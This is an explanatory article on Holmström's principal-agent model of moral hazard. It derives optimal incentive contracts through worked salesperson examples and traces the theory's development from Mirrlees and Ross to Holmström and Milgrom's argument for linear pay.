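# Holmström's hidden action model: the optimal linear incentive contract and why it is hard to reach in practice

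## The problem of paying for work that cannot be observed

The hidden action model is an economic theory of how one party, the principal, should pay another, the agent, for work that the principal cannot watch. Economists call this problem "moral hazard", a phrase from nineteenth-century fire insurance, where it meant the risk that insured people would grow careless. Bengt Holmström, a Finnish economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the best-known version of the model in 1979 and shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics with Oliver Hart for their work on contracts. Under further assumptions, added later, the best contract is a salary plus a fixed share of output, and a short formula gives the share.

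A business owner who hires a salesperson to visit customers in another city sees the orders that come in each month, but not how many calls he made or how well he prepared. A poor month may mean that he was idle or that the customers had no money. If she pays him a flat wage, his income is the same whatever he does, so he will choose the level of effort he finds least unpleasant, as Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2016) point out in *Moral Hazard*, a survey of the theory. That level need not be zero, since some people would rather do a little work than sit idle. If she pays him only commission, he has a reason to work, but his income now varies with luck. Most people dislike that, so he will want higher average pay before he agrees. The owner has to decide how much of this risk he should bear in order to get him to work.

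### The order of events

The owner first offers a contract that states what she will pay for each possible level of sales. The salesperson accepts or refuses. If he refuses, he gets his outside option, which is the value to him of his next best job. If he accepts, he chooses how hard to work. Chance then also affects sales. Both of them see the level of sales, and the owner pays the amount the contract sets for that level.

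Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, writes effort as e and output as x. Output depends on effort and on a random term ε, which covers market conditions and errors of measurement; in the simplest version x = e + ε. The contract is a function s, so that s(x) is the pay when output is x. The agent ends up with

u(s(x)) − c(e),

where u turns money into satisfaction and c(e) is the cost of effort to him. For an agent who dislikes risk, u flattens out as pay rises: a thousand dollars lost hurts more than a thousand dollars gained pleases. The principal keeps the rest, x − s(x), and cares only about its average. That makes her risk neutral, which is plausible for an owner with many salespeople whose good and bad months cancel out.

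"Effort" here can mean any choice that burdens the agent and helps the principal, such as a lawyer's care over a brief or a chief executive's willingness to close a favourite project.

### The owner's problem and its two constraints

It helps to think of the owner as choosing a pair: a pay schedule s and an effort level e that she wants the schedule to bring about. She picks the pair that leaves her the most on average:

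maximise E[x − s(x) | e]

subject to

E[u(s(x)) | e] − c(e) ≥ U  (participation constraint)

E[u(s(x)) | e] − c(e) ≥ E[u(s(x)) | e′] − c(e′) for every other effort e′  (incentive constraint)

Here E[… | e] means the average over luck when effort is e, and U is the value of the outside option.

The participation constraint is the condition that the salesperson would sign the contract. After he accounts for the effort and the risk, the contract must be worth at least as much to him, on average, as his next best job. If the owner makes him bear more risk, she must also raise his average pay, so she ends up paying for that risk. Holmström concludes that both parties have an interest in finding the best contract in the model, "but not necessarily in practice".

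The incentive constraint is the condition that the agent would choose to do the work. The owner cannot write "effort e" into the contract, because nobody could enforce it. She can only arrange the pay so that e is the level he would pick for himself. This constraint also makes the problem hard to solve, because it puts the agent's maximisation inside the owner's. Economists usually avoid this by allowing only two effort levels or by replacing the constraint with the condition that a small change in effort gains the agent nothing. Mirrlees (1999) showed in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, completed in 1975, that the second shortcut can give wrong answers.

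Real contracts often face limits that this program leaves out. A minimum wage or the salesperson's lack of savings sets a floor on pay, and the law sometimes sets a ceiling. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo cite the European Union's rule that a banker's variable pay may not exceed 100 percent of the fixed part. With a floor in place, the owner may have to pay the salesperson more than his outside option to create a large enough gap between pay for good results and pay for bad ones.

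### Who knows what

| | Owner | Salesperson |
|---|---|---|
| The contract and the output | Knows | Knows |
| How likely each output is at each effort level | Knows | Knows, and agrees with her |
| His attitude to risk, his cost of effort, his outside option | Knows | Knows |
| The effort he puts in | Does not see | Knows |
| The luck of the month | Does not see | Does not know when he chooses his effort |

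The assumption in the third row is very strong. An owner can look up last month's sales, but she has no record of how much her salesperson minds an uncertain income or an extra hour of calls. In *The Economic Theory of Agency*, Ross (1973) solved the problem for a principal who knows exactly which action the agent will take under every fee schedule, and acknowledged that a principal without that knowledge would have to treat the agent's response as another random quantity.

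The owner cannot see the agent's effort, but under this assumption she can work out what it will be, because she knows the contract and how he will respond to it. She still lacks evidence that a contract could refer to and a court could check. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper to that year's economics prize, explains that the same difficulty arises when the owner can see the effort but nobody can describe it in advance or prove it afterwards.

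Hidden action differs from adverse selection, a related problem, because the two sides start out equally informed. Under adverse selection, the agent already knows something relevant that the principal does not, such as his own ability, before he signs the contract.

### First-best and second-best effort

Suppose that effort e brings in, on average, e thousand dollars of gross profit a month and costs the salesperson the equivalent of e²/20 thousand dollars. One more unit of effort then adds 1 thousand dollars of profit and costs him e/10 thousand, so raising effort is worthwhile until e = 10, where the average profit is 10 thousand and the effort costs him 5 thousand. If his outside option is worth 2 thousand, an owner who could observe effort would pay him a flat 7 thousand on condition that he worked at level 10, and would keep 3 thousand on average. The salesperson would bear no risk,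 which is efficient because he is risk-averse and the owner is risk-neutral.

That effort of 10 is the first-best effort, which the parties would choose if they could observe effort and write it into the contract. Second-best effort is the level that results from the best contract available when effort is hidden, found by solving the program with both constraints. Below, "optimal effort" means second-best effort unless otherwise noted.

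(Holmström's lecture defines first-best effort as the level that maximises average output minus c(e). That is right when the cost of effort is a sum of money, as in the example. When c(e) is a loss of satisfaction, the thing to subtract is the wage that makes up for it, and the answer can differ.)

Readers of the empirical literature need to check which benchmark a study uses. Suppose a risk-averse salesperson's first-best effort is 10, but the best feasible contract brings about an effort of 6. His effort is then 40 percent below the first-best level but equal to the second-best level, so no change to his contract would help. Many field studies use neither benchmark. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites Edward Lazear's study of an auto-glass company, where output per worker rose 44 percent after a switch from fixed pay to piece rates. This gain over fixed pay is good evidence that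 workers respond to incentives, but it does not show whether the piece rate was too high, too low or about right.

### Three cases in which hidden effort costs nothing

Holmström lists three situations in which the owner can get first-best effort at no extra cost without observing it.

If there is no uncertainty and sales depend on effort alone, the owner can work out the agent's effort from the sales figure. She pays him 7 thousand when profit reaches 10 and nothing when it falls short, so he works at level 10. Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, proved that luck can also play a part, provided both sides can observe it afterwards. An owner who knows exactly how much a recession reduced sales can add that amount back and deduce the effort.

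Hidden effort is also harmless when the agent is risk neutral, because the owner can rent him the business. He pays her a fixed 3 thousand a month and keeps all the profit, so he has reason to choose effort level 10. On average he makes 10 thousand, less 3 thousand in rent and the equivalent of 5 thousand in effort, which leaves him with 2 thousand, the same as his outside option. The Academy calls this a franchise contract and says it requires the agent to have enough money. If bad luck can reduce the month's profit by as much as 8 thousand, in the worst month he takes in 2 thousand, owes 3 thousand, and has to cover the difference himself. A salesperson who dislikes risk would accept the same deal only at a lower rent, and at some point the owner does better by keeping part of the risk.

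The remaining case works even for an agent who dislikes risk. Suppose that luck adds or subtracts at most 8 thousand, with every amount in between equally likely. At effort 10, profit always lands between 2 and 18, so a profit below 2 proves that he shirked. The owner can pay a flat 7 whenever profit is at least 2 and impose a heavy fine otherwise. If he lowers his effort to 9, profit lands between 1 and 17 and falls below 2 one month in sixteen, so a gap of 16 thousand between the wage and the penalty is enough to keep him at 10. At that effort he is certain to avoid the fine, so he bears no risk.

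A penalty for low profit is sure to spare an honest worker only if there is a limit to how far bad luck can reduce profit. With bell-shaped noise, any profit is possible at any effort, so a terrible month suggests shirking but doesn't prove it, and an honest worker will sometimes be penalized. Even so, Mirrlees showed that under some conditions, contracts based on results alone can come arbitrarily close to the first-best outcome. They do so by imposing an extreme penalty for results that would be very unlikely if the worker had done his job. The Academy rightly remarks that legal contracts in modern societies do not take this form.

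### Where the model came from

The theory developed over about a decade. Spence and Zeckhauser (1971), in *Insurance, Information, and Individual Action*, compared two insurers. One sees both a customer's loss and the precautions he took, such as fireproofing his house, so it can refuse to pay careless customers and fully insure the rest. The other sees only the loss, so it has to leave customers with some of the risk to keep them taking care. This is already the trade-off between insurance and incentives, with the insurer in the employer's role.

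Two years later, Ross gave the principal's problem its name and its general form. In his model, the agent cares only about the fee and does not mind the work, so the two sides can disagree only because their attitudes to risk differ. Mirrlees studied the general case in which the agent dislikes effort and the principal cannot observe it. He also introduced an approach that nearly everyone has since adopted, which treats the agent as choosing a probability distribution over results instead of tracking effort and luck separately. Working harder shifts this distribution so that good results become more likely.

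Three papers from 1979 then examined how the principal should use extra information about the agent's behaviour. Harris and Raviv, whose examples include a sales manager and a salesman, showed that monitoring is worthless if the agent is risk neutral but can otherwise help. Shavell (1979), in *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship*, described the best fee schedules when the principal sees only the outcome and when she also has imperfect information about the agent's activity. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, used Mirrlees's formulation to show that an additional piece of evidence is worth putting in the contract exactly when it carries information about effort that output does not, however noisy. Shavell had independently proved that such informative evidence has value, and Holmström also proved that uninformative evidence has none. His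 paper also gave a general condition for the shape of the best pay schedule, in which pay depends on how strongly each result indicates effort, and showed that the second-best outcome is strictly worse than the first-best outside special cases like the hard-edged one.

The 1979 paper neither assumes a linear contract nor derives one. In its worked example, the pay schedule is curved. A repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down, and output x is proportional to the running time. His satisfaction is twice the square root of his pay, minus the square of his effort. If effort is observable, the solution is an effort of 1 and flat pay of 1/4. If effort is hidden, the solution is an effort of 1/2 and pay of (x/2 + 1/4)². He then gets 1/16 if the machine fails at once, 1/4 if it runs for the average time, and 25/16 if it runs for four times the average.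 Once x passes 1.5, each further unit of output raises his pay by more than a unit. Comparing the two efforts does not isolate the effect of hiding effort, because Holmström holds fixed the weight on the repairman's satisfaction, not his outside option, and the repairman is better off in the hidden-effort solution. Holmström adds that other assumptions about luck and preferences easily produce schedules that are concave, linear or even two-peaked.

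Linear pay has a separate history. Ross had derived linear fees, but only for pairs of people whose attitudes to risk fit together in a particular way, and Joseph Stiglitz had studied linear incentives in the mid-1970s. In 1978 Leonid Hurwicz and Leonard Shapiro justified the fifty-fifty split common in sharecropping as a rule that does well in the worst case. In 1987 Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the argument for a salary plus a calculated share of output, which required a different model of what the agent can do.

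## Choosing what pay should depend on

The owner can choose any form of pay schedule, such as a commission, a bonus for passing a target, or a separately chosen sum for every level of sales. Holmström argues for leaving the form open at first, because a model that assumes a commission cannot explain why some jobs pay commissions and others pay bonuses. With only two levels of effort, the general solution takes a few lines of algebra.

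### The best contract with two effort levels

Suppose the salesperson either works hard (H) or takes it easy (L), which costs him cH or cL units of satisfaction, with cH the larger. Let fH(x) be the probability of output x if he works hard, and fL(x) the probability if he does not. The owner wants him to work hard. (If she were content with low effort, a flat wage would do.) She chooses the pay s(x) for each output to maximise

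Σ [x − s(x)] fH(x)

+ λ { Σ u(s(x)) fH(x) − cH − U }

+ μ { Σ u(s(x)) [fH(x) − fL(x)] − (cH − cL) }

where Σ adds up over all levels of output. The first line is her average profit. The second contains the participation constraint and the third the incentive constraint, each written as the margin by which the contract meets it. The numbers λ and μ are Lagrange multipliers, which put a price on each constraint. At the margin, λ is what it costs the owner when his outside option improves by one unit of satisfaction, and μ is what it costs her when slacking becomes one unit more attractive.

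The pay for each output appears only in its own terms of these sums, so she can set it separately. Raising s(x) by a dollar costs her fH(x) dollars on average. If u′ is the satisfaction he gets from one more dollar, the raise adds u′(s(x)) fH(x) to his average satisfaction and u′(s(x)) [fH(x) − fL(x)] to his reason for working hard. At the best schedule the cost equals the two gains, each multiplied by its price:

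fH(x) = λ u′(s(x)) fH(x) + μ u′(s(x)) [fH(x) − fL(x)]

Dividing both sides by u′(s(x)) fH(x) gives

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − fL(x)/fH(x)]  for every x.

The left side is the number of dollars it takes to give the agent one more unit of satisfaction when output is x. It rises with his pay because he is risk-averse. If effort were observable, the incentive constraint would disappear and μ would be zero. The left side would then be the same at every output, and so would his pay. When effort is hidden, μ has to be positive, because flat pay would give him no reason to work hard. λ is also positive. Otherwise the owner could save money by lowering his satisfaction by the same amount at every output, without changing his incentive to work.

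### A worked example

Suppose the salesperson spends a day pitching to one customer, who either buys or doesn't. His satisfaction from pay equals the square root of the dollar amount. High effort reduces his satisfaction by 2 units and leads to a sale with probability 0.8, while low effort doesn't reduce it and leads to a sale with probability 0.4. His outside option would give him 10 units of satisfaction.

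Write a for his satisfaction from the pay for success and b for his satisfaction from the pay for failure. He works hard if 0.8a + 0.2b − 2 is at least 0.4a + 0.6b, which means that a must exceed b by at least 5. He accepts the contract if 0.8a + 0.2b − 2 is at least 10. The cheapest way to meet both requirements is to meet them exactly, with a = 13 and b = 8. Squaring these gives pay of 169 for success and 64 for failure. With λ = 24 and μ = 4, the condition holds for both results:

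| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with high effort, fH | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability with low effort, fL | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| fL/fH | 0.5 | 3 |
| Pay, s | 169 | 64 |
| Left side, 1/u′(s) = 2√s | 26 | 16 |
| Right side, 24 + 4(1 − fL/fH) | 26 | 16 |

The owner pays 0.8 × 169 + 0.2 × 64 = 148 dollars on average. If she could observe effort, she would pay a flat 144 dollars, whose square root, 12, covers his outside option and his effort. The 4-dollar difference is the cost of risk.

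She still has to decide whether high effort is worth paying for. Low effort costs her a flat 100 dollars. High effort costs 48 dollars more and raises the chance of success by 0.4, so it pays off if a success is worth at least 120 dollars more to her than a failure. If she could observe effort, the extra cost would be 44 dollars and the threshold 110. So when a success is worth 115 dollars more, she settles for low effort, though she would ask for high effort if she could observe it.

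In *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, Grossman and Hart (1983) solve the general problem in the same two steps. They find the cheapest schedule that brings about each level of effort, then compare the levels. They also choose satisfactions first, like the 13 and 8 above, and then convert them to pay. This makes the constraints linear and the cost convex, so any schedule that no small change can improve is the cheapest overall.

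### Why pay follows the evidence

The ratio fH(x)/fL(x) is the likelihood ratio. It is 2 for a success, which is twice as likely if the salesperson worked hard, and 1/3 for a failure. A result with a ratio of 1 would be no evidence about effort, and the condition would set pay for it at 144. Success earns him 25 more than this and failure 80 less, because failure is the stronger evidence. The value of the sale to the owner does not enter the condition. It affects whether she wants high effort, but once she does, pay depends on output only because output is evidence of effort.

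Holmström calls this "quite surprising" because the owner already knows from the contract that the agent worked hard. When a pitch fails, she knows he was unlucky but still pays him 64.

This is because she chooses the schedule before he chooses his effort, to make slacking unattractive. A penalty for failure falls on a hard worker one time in five and on a slacker three times in five. Penalties deter slacking at the lowest cost when they fall on results that slackers get much more often than hard workers do, and the likelihood ratio measures how much more often. Holmström concedes in a footnote to his 1979 paper that the inference reading is not quite accurate, but defends it as close to how people reason in practice.

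For this to work, the owner has to stick to the contract. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, points out that once the agent has done the work, and before anyone knows the result, both sides would gain by replacing the contract with a fixed payment. In the example, the salesperson would accept a certain 145 dollars instead of his uncertain pay, and the owner would save 3 dollars on average. But if the salesperson knew in the morning to expect this offer, he would take the day off.

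### The informativeness principle

The same condition shows which other facts belong in the contract. Suppose both sides also observe a signal y, such as a customer's report or a rival's sales. The derivation goes through as before, with fH(x, y) and fL(x, y) in place of fH(x) and fL(x). If the likelihood ratio changes with y for a given x, the best pay must change with y too. If it doesn't, y should stay out of the contract. That happens when the probabilities split into two factors,

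f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) h(y | x),

so that effort affects y only through x. This is the reasoning behind the informativeness principle, the result from Holmström's 1979 paper that a signal is valuable if and only if it adds information about effort.

Even a very noisy signal can improve the contract, although it makes pay more erratic. Suppose the owner phones the salesperson once during the day. The salesperson answers 50 percent of the time if he is working hard and 40 percent of the time if he isn't, whether or not the customer buys. The best contract then pays about 172 dollars for a success if he answered and 162 if he did not. For a failure, it pays 88 if he answered and 52 if he did not. Average pay drops from 148 to about 147.70. The signal helps because when pay depends on it only slightly, the added risk is tiny compared with the added incentive. A coin toss would add risk but no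 incentive, so the best contract does not include random bonuses.

The saving is 30 cents, which may be less than the cost of the call. The principle establishes that a signal has some value, but not how much. Its value is at most that of observing effort directly, which is 4 dollars here. Holmström also notes that an informative signal may be useless if the parties have already limited themselves to a simple form of contract, such as a linear one.

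Insurance deductibles are an application of this principle. Suppose that burglars break into 5 percent of careful households each year and 10 percent of careless ones, but that locking the door has no effect on how much they take. Every size of loss is then twice as likely for a careless household, so once the insurer knows that a burglary occurred, the size of the loss gives it no further information about care. The customer should therefore pay a fixed amount after each burglary, which gives them a reason to lock the door, and the insurer should cover the rest, however large. If precautions also affected how much burglars took, the customer's share would vary with the size of the loss.

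A signal can also be useful when it concerns only luck. In an extension of his repairman example, Holmström adds a part that the repairman does not maintain. For the same running time, the repairman should earn more if that part caused the breakdown than if one of his own did. The same logic supports relative performance pay. If every salesperson in the region had a bad month, one person's poor sales are weaker evidence that he slacked, so his pay should depend partly on what the others sold. His own sales depend on things he doesn't control, and the comparison removes some of their effect on his pay. Accountants sometimes say that pay should depend only on what an employee controls, but that rule would exclude the comparison, because he doesn't control his colleagues' sales.

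Actual pay often departs from this advice. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a 2001 study by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who found that many chief executives' contracts fail to filter out luck. Firms with a dominant shareholder filtered it out better, which suggests that executives elsewhere had some control over their own pay. There are also good reasons to depart from the advice. Holmström warns that colleagues whose pay depends on beating each other may stop cooperating or agree to slow down together. He also warns that shielding oil executives' pay from the oil price would distort their investment decisions. The advice holds in full only when the agent can supply just one kind of effort.

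### Continuous effort and the first-order approach

Most agents can work a little harder or a little less hard. If effort e can take any value in a range, the condition becomes

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ fe(x | e)/f(x | e),

where f(x | e) is the probability (or density) of x at effort e, and fe is the rate at which it changes as effort rises. The ratio fe/f is positive for results that become more likely with a little more effort and negative for those that become less likely. This is the condition in Holmström's 1979 paper, written for a risk-neutral principal.

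The curved pay schedule in Holmström's repairman example follows from the condition 1/u′ = λ + μ(fe/f). In the example, 1/u′ is the square root of pay, and fe/f is (x − e)/e². With e = 1/2, λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/8, the square root of pay is 1/2 + (4x − 2)/8 = x/2 + 1/4, so pay is (x/2 + 1/4)².

This version relies on the shortcut that Mirrlees showed can fail, known as the first-order approach. It replaces the incentive constraint with one equation,

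Σ u(s(x)) fe(x | e) = c′(e),

which requires that a slight change in effort gain the agent nothing. (With continuous output, the sum becomes an integral.) If his payoff has a single peak as effort varies, the equation picks it out. With two peaks, it holds at both of them and at the bottom of the valley in between, so the owner may design a contract around an effort level that the agent would never choose. Holmström could check his repairman. Under the contract above, the repairman's average payoff is e + 1/2 − e², which has one peak, at e = 1/2. For the general case he left the question open.

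The agent's expected payoff can have more than one peak as effort varies when the contract pays nothing for a wide range of poor results. Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, compute an example in which pay cannot be negative and output is normally distributed around the agent's effort, with a standard deviation of 50,000 dollars. If the agent's outside option is worth minus 1,000 dollars, the principal can offer a contract that pays zero unless output is quite high. The agent's expected payoff then has one peak near the intended effort and another at zero effort, where he relies on luck to be paid. The first-order approach ignores the peak at zero and gives the wrong contract.

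Economists spent decades looking for conditions that rule this out. Rogerson (1985), in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, proved that two are enough:

- Under the monotone likelihood ratio condition, fe/f never falls as x rises, so higher output is always better evidence of effort.
- Under the convexity of the distribution function condition, the probability of ending up at or below any given output falls with effort, but by less and less for each extra unit.

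The first condition makes pay rise with output. The agent's average satisfaction then equals his satisfaction from the highest pay, minus the satisfaction that each step up in pay would add, weighted by the probability that he misses that step. Under the second condition, effort reduces these probabilities at a diminishing rate. Each extra unit of effort therefore gains him less while the burden of effort grows, so his payoff has a single peak.

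Stole shows that the common version of this argument is circular. Pay rises with output only if the multiplier μ is positive, and the usual proof that μ is positive assumes that the first-order approach is valid. Rogerson avoided this circularity by first requiring only that a little more effort not hurt the agent. The multiplier on such an inequality cannot be negative. He then showed that the inequality holds as an equality at the solution.

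The second condition is very demanding. When output is effort plus luck, it requires the density of luck to increase throughout its range, so that the best luck is also the most likely. This excludes every bell-shaped distribution. Jewitt (1988), in *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, objected that very few textbook distributions satisfy the condition, and that Rogerson's conditions do not work when the principal observes more than one signal, the case the informativeness principle is about. Jewitt's replacement conditions cover several signals and more distributions. For example, when the agent has exponential utility, so that his dislike of a given gamble doesn't depend on his wealth, they allow output to follow a Poisson distribution, as a count of sales might. Conlon (2009), in *Two New Conditions Supporting the First‐Order Approach to Multisignal Principal–Agent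 Problems*, extended both Rogerson's and Jewitt's methods to several signals.

Jewitt's conditions also limit how sharply pay can accelerate as output rises, so they do not cover a manager with stock options or an employee whose pay has a floor. Azevedo and Wolff prove that, for many common distributions and an agent who is at least moderately risk-averse, the first-order approach is valid whenever his outside option is good enough. A better outside option forces the principal to pay something for mediocre results, which makes giving up relatively less attractive. In their example, the approach is valid at every positive outside option they plot, up to $50,000. In their wider set of numerical experiments, the only exceptions come from a fat-tailed distribution of luck, for which an extremely bad result is only weak evidence of slacking.

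This makes the shortcut much safer than its reputation suggests, at least when the agent has a decent alternative to the job. When the shortcut fails, a computer can still find the contract in a fraction of a second. Azevedo and Wolff's algorithm solves the problem with the shortcut, finds the deviation that would tempt the agent most, adds a constraint against it, and repeats until no deviation tempts the agent.

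### When more output should mean less pay

Since pay follows the likelihood ratio, it rises with output only if the ratio does. Stole gives an example with three levels of output:

| | Low output | Middling output | High output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with high effort | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probability with low effort | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 − fL/fH | −0.25 | −3 | 0.8 |

Suppose a salesperson can either work hard to win one big account, which he may lose, or make little effort and collect small orders from old customers. High effort raises his chance of beating any given level of output, but a middling result is four times as likely with low effort. The best contract therefore pays least for middling output. If his preferences, cost of effort and outside option are the same as in the worked example, it pays about 135 dollars for low output, 52 for middling output and 176 for high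 output.

The same thing can happen when output is effort plus luck. Suppose luck adds roughly 0 in bad times and roughly 10 in good times, and effort is either 1 or 2. An output near 11 then suggests good times and low effort, while an output near 2 suggests bad times and high effort. Holmström concludes that the agent should earn more for the lower output, and calls this empirically implausible.

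Employers avoid contracts in which pay sometimes falls as output rises partly because the agent can often destroy or hide output. A salesperson with a middling day would hide a few orders to raise their pay from 52 dollars to 135. If the owner can't prevent that, she has to choose among schedules in which pay never falls as output rises. The other common way to rule out falling pay is to assume the monotone likelihood ratio condition, which is enough to make pay rise with output when there are two effort levels.

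With more than two effort levels, pay may not always rise with output. The right side of the condition then contains a separate term for each alternative effort that tempts the agent, including efforts above the intended one, and the sum of those terms can fall as output rises even when each likelihood ratio is monotone in output. Grossman and Hart found a counterexample with a finite number of outputs. Without further assumptions, they could prove only that pay cannot fall over the whole range of output. Ke and Ryan (2017), in *Monotonicity of optimal contracts without the first-order approach*, showed that the difficulty disappears, under some technical assumptions, when output can take any value in an interval. Only one alternative effort then matters, and the best contract satisfies the two-effort condition with that alternative in place of L, even where the first-order approach fails.

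Even where pay rises with output, the condition does not explain why the relationship is so often linear. Piece rates are common in trades where chance affects output in very different ways, so Holmström concludes that similar likelihood ratios cannot be the reason.

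## Deciding whether pay should be linear

The general model does not explain linear pay. When luck follows a bell curve, the model may not have a best contract. Mirrlees discovered this problem in the 1970s, and efforts to get around it led to the best-known argument for linear pay.

### Mirrlees's punishment scheme

Suppose that monthly sales equal effort plus normally distributed luck, and that working hard raises average sales by one standard deviation of that luck. The owner pays a flat wage unless sales fall below a cutoff, in which case she pays much less. Write D for the satisfaction the salesperson then loses, pH and pL for the probability of this happening with high and low effort, and c for the satisfaction that high effort costs him. He works hard if (pL − pH)D is at least c, so the mildest punishment that works is D = c/(pL − pH). On average, a hard worker then loses

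pH × D = c/(pL/pH − 1).

The owner has to raise the flat wage to make up for this loss, so it measures what hidden effort costs her. It shrinks as the ratio pL/pH grows, and with normal luck the ratio grows without limit as she lowers the cutoff:

| Cutoff, in standard deviations below a hard worker's average | pH | pL | Punishment needed, D | Hard worker's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 50% | 2.9c | 0.47c |
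| 2 | 2.3% | 16% | 7.4c | 0.17c |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 47c | 0.06c |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 759c | 0.02c |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 32,000c | 0.01c |

Each row brings her closer to the first-best outcome, but none reaches it. Whatever cutoff she picks, she can do better with a lower one and a harsher punishment, so there is no best contract. The same problem appears in the condition for the best pay schedule, 1/u′ = λ + μ(1 − fL/fH). As output falls, fL/fH grows until the right side is negative, but 1/u′ is always positive.

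The scheme works because, when results are normally distributed, very bad ones are strong evidence of slacking. A result three standard deviations below the hard worker's average is 12 times as likely if the agent slacked as if he worked hard, and a result five standard deviations below is 90 times as likely. Holmström compares this to the case where bad luck can lower the result only so far, so a low enough result proves that the agent slacked.

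No employer could use the lower rows of the table, because they require an agent whose satisfaction can fall without limit. In the earlier example with square-root satisfaction, effort lowered the salesperson's satisfaction by 2 units and his wage raised it by about 12. Paying him nothing takes away only those 12 units, but a cutoff two standard deviations down requires a punishment of nearly 15. The owner would also have to know the odds of events she will never see, such as the one in the last row, which happens in one month out of 3.5 million.

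If luck has fatter tails than the normal curve, as in some of Azevedo and Wolff's experiments, the worst months are almost as likely for a hard worker as for a slacker. Lowering the scheme's cutoff then eventually makes the contract more expensive.

Even so, Gibbons (2001) points out in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* that a contract with one such step can beat the best linear contract in the same model. An economist who assumes linear pay in that model is therefore assuming a contract the owner would reject.

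### Effort chosen day by day

The agent in Mirrlees's example chooses his effort once and then waits for the result. A real salesperson can often see by the middle of the month that he will avoid a disastrous total, and can then ease off without fear of punishment. Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, let the agent watch his progress and found that the best contract became simple.

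In the version with separate periods, the salesperson makes one pitch a day and sells one unit or none. Each morning he decides how hard to work, knowing all the earlier results. The owner pays him at the end of the month and can base the pay on the whole day-by-day record. The salesperson has exponential utility, and effort costs him money, for example because he gives up paid work elsewhere.

The argument starts from the last day. Suppose he has already earned W dollars, net of what his effort has cost him. If the last day brings him s dollars and that day's effort costs him k, his satisfaction is

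−exp(−r(W + s − k)) = exp(−rW) × [−exp(−r(s − k))],

where r is his risk aversion. The first factor is a positive number that he can no longer change, so W has no effect on how hard he wants to work or which gambles he would accept. The cheapest way to get him to work on the last day is therefore the same after a good month as after a bad one: pay s1 for a sale and s0 for no sale. Since the last day is then worth the same to him whatever happens before it, the same reasoning applies to the day before, and so on back to the first. If he makes N sales in T days, he gets

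T × s0 + N × (s1 − s0),

which is a salary plus a fixed amount per sale. It doesn't matter on which days he made the sales.

Suppose a salesperson's chance of making a sale each day is 0.8 with high effort and 0.4 with low effort. A day of high effort costs him 20 dollars, his risk aversion r is 0.01 per dollar, and his outside option is worth 100 dollars a day. The cheapest daily contract that induces high effort pays about 83 dollars without a sale and 132 with one. Over 20 working days, that comes to a salary of 1,667 dollars plus 48 dollars per sale.

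Holmström and Milgrom also studied an agent who adjusts his effort continuously while small random shocks push the total up and down. The final total is then normally distributed, as in Mirrlees's example, but the best contract is linear. The owner can find this contract by assuming that the agent chooses his effort once and that she must use a linear contract. These assumptions give the short formula for the premium.

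When periods are separate, the best contract is linear in the number of times each outcome occurs, which may not amount to a fixed percentage of revenue. If a pitch can end in no order, a small order or a large one, the best contract pays one bonus for each small order and another for each large one. A large order that brings in ten times as much revenue as a small one need not earn ten times the bonus.

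### How a quota invites gaming

Suppose the owner instead pays a bonus of 1,000 dollars for reaching 16 sales in the month, which is what a hard worker averages. With one day left, a sale is worth 1,000 dollars to a salesperson who has made 15 and nothing to one who has made 14 or 16. A salesperson with 14 or 16 has no reason to work that day. If a customer is ready to sign, he would rather date the order to the next month, when it counts toward a new bonus. Holmström describes this gaming as common, and field studies have also found it.

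Under the linear contract, a sale earns him 48 dollars on any day and at any total, so he gains nothing by moving it to another day. Only linear pay has this property, because wherever a schedule bends or jumps, one more sale earns more at some totals than at others. Linear pay doesn't help, though, if the owner is measuring the wrong thing. Gibbons gives the example of Sears, which dropped a commission plan for its car mechanics in 1992 after they misled customers into paying for unnecessary repairs.

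It is less clear that gaming is why pay is linear in the 1987 model. Holmström and Milgrom attributed their result partly to the agent's many opportunities to exploit complicated rules. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, objects that the result comes from the model's stationary structure, in which the agent faces the same problem at every moment. The derivation above supports Carroll, since it relies on the days being alike and makes no use of the agent's ability to exploit a nonlinear rule. Holmström and Milgrom suspected that linear rules are popular because they are robust, but admitted that their model did not make this point "as effectively as we would like".

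### What each assumption contributes

If effort directly reduces the agent's satisfaction instead of costing him money, a fixed bonus motivates him less as his earnings build up. The salesperson with square-root satisfaction in the earlier example earned 169 dollars for a success and 64 for a failure. If he spends nothing until the end of the month, he has about 2,800 dollars after 19 days. The 105-dollar difference was worth 5 units of satisfaction when he had no other earnings, but it now adds less than 1 unit, so he stops working. To keep him going, the owner has to offer more dollars per sale as his earnings grow, which makes total pay convex, as Edmans and Gabaix (2008) explain in *Tractability and Detail-Neutrality in Incentive Contracting*. When effort costs money, higher earnings reduce the value of the bonus and the burden of the effort equally.

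With most utility functions other than the exponential, a lucky start changes how much the agent minds risk, and therefore the best bonus for the remaining days. Hemmer (2017), in *Aggregation and Convexity in the Provision of Dynamic Incentives*, identifies another kind of preferences that keeps most of the model's simplicity. Under these preferences, the best contract has a convex part as well as a linear one.

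The days must also be alike and unconnected. If today's calls bring in next week's orders, or if the first week reveals how good the territory is, the best contract for the last day depends on what came before.

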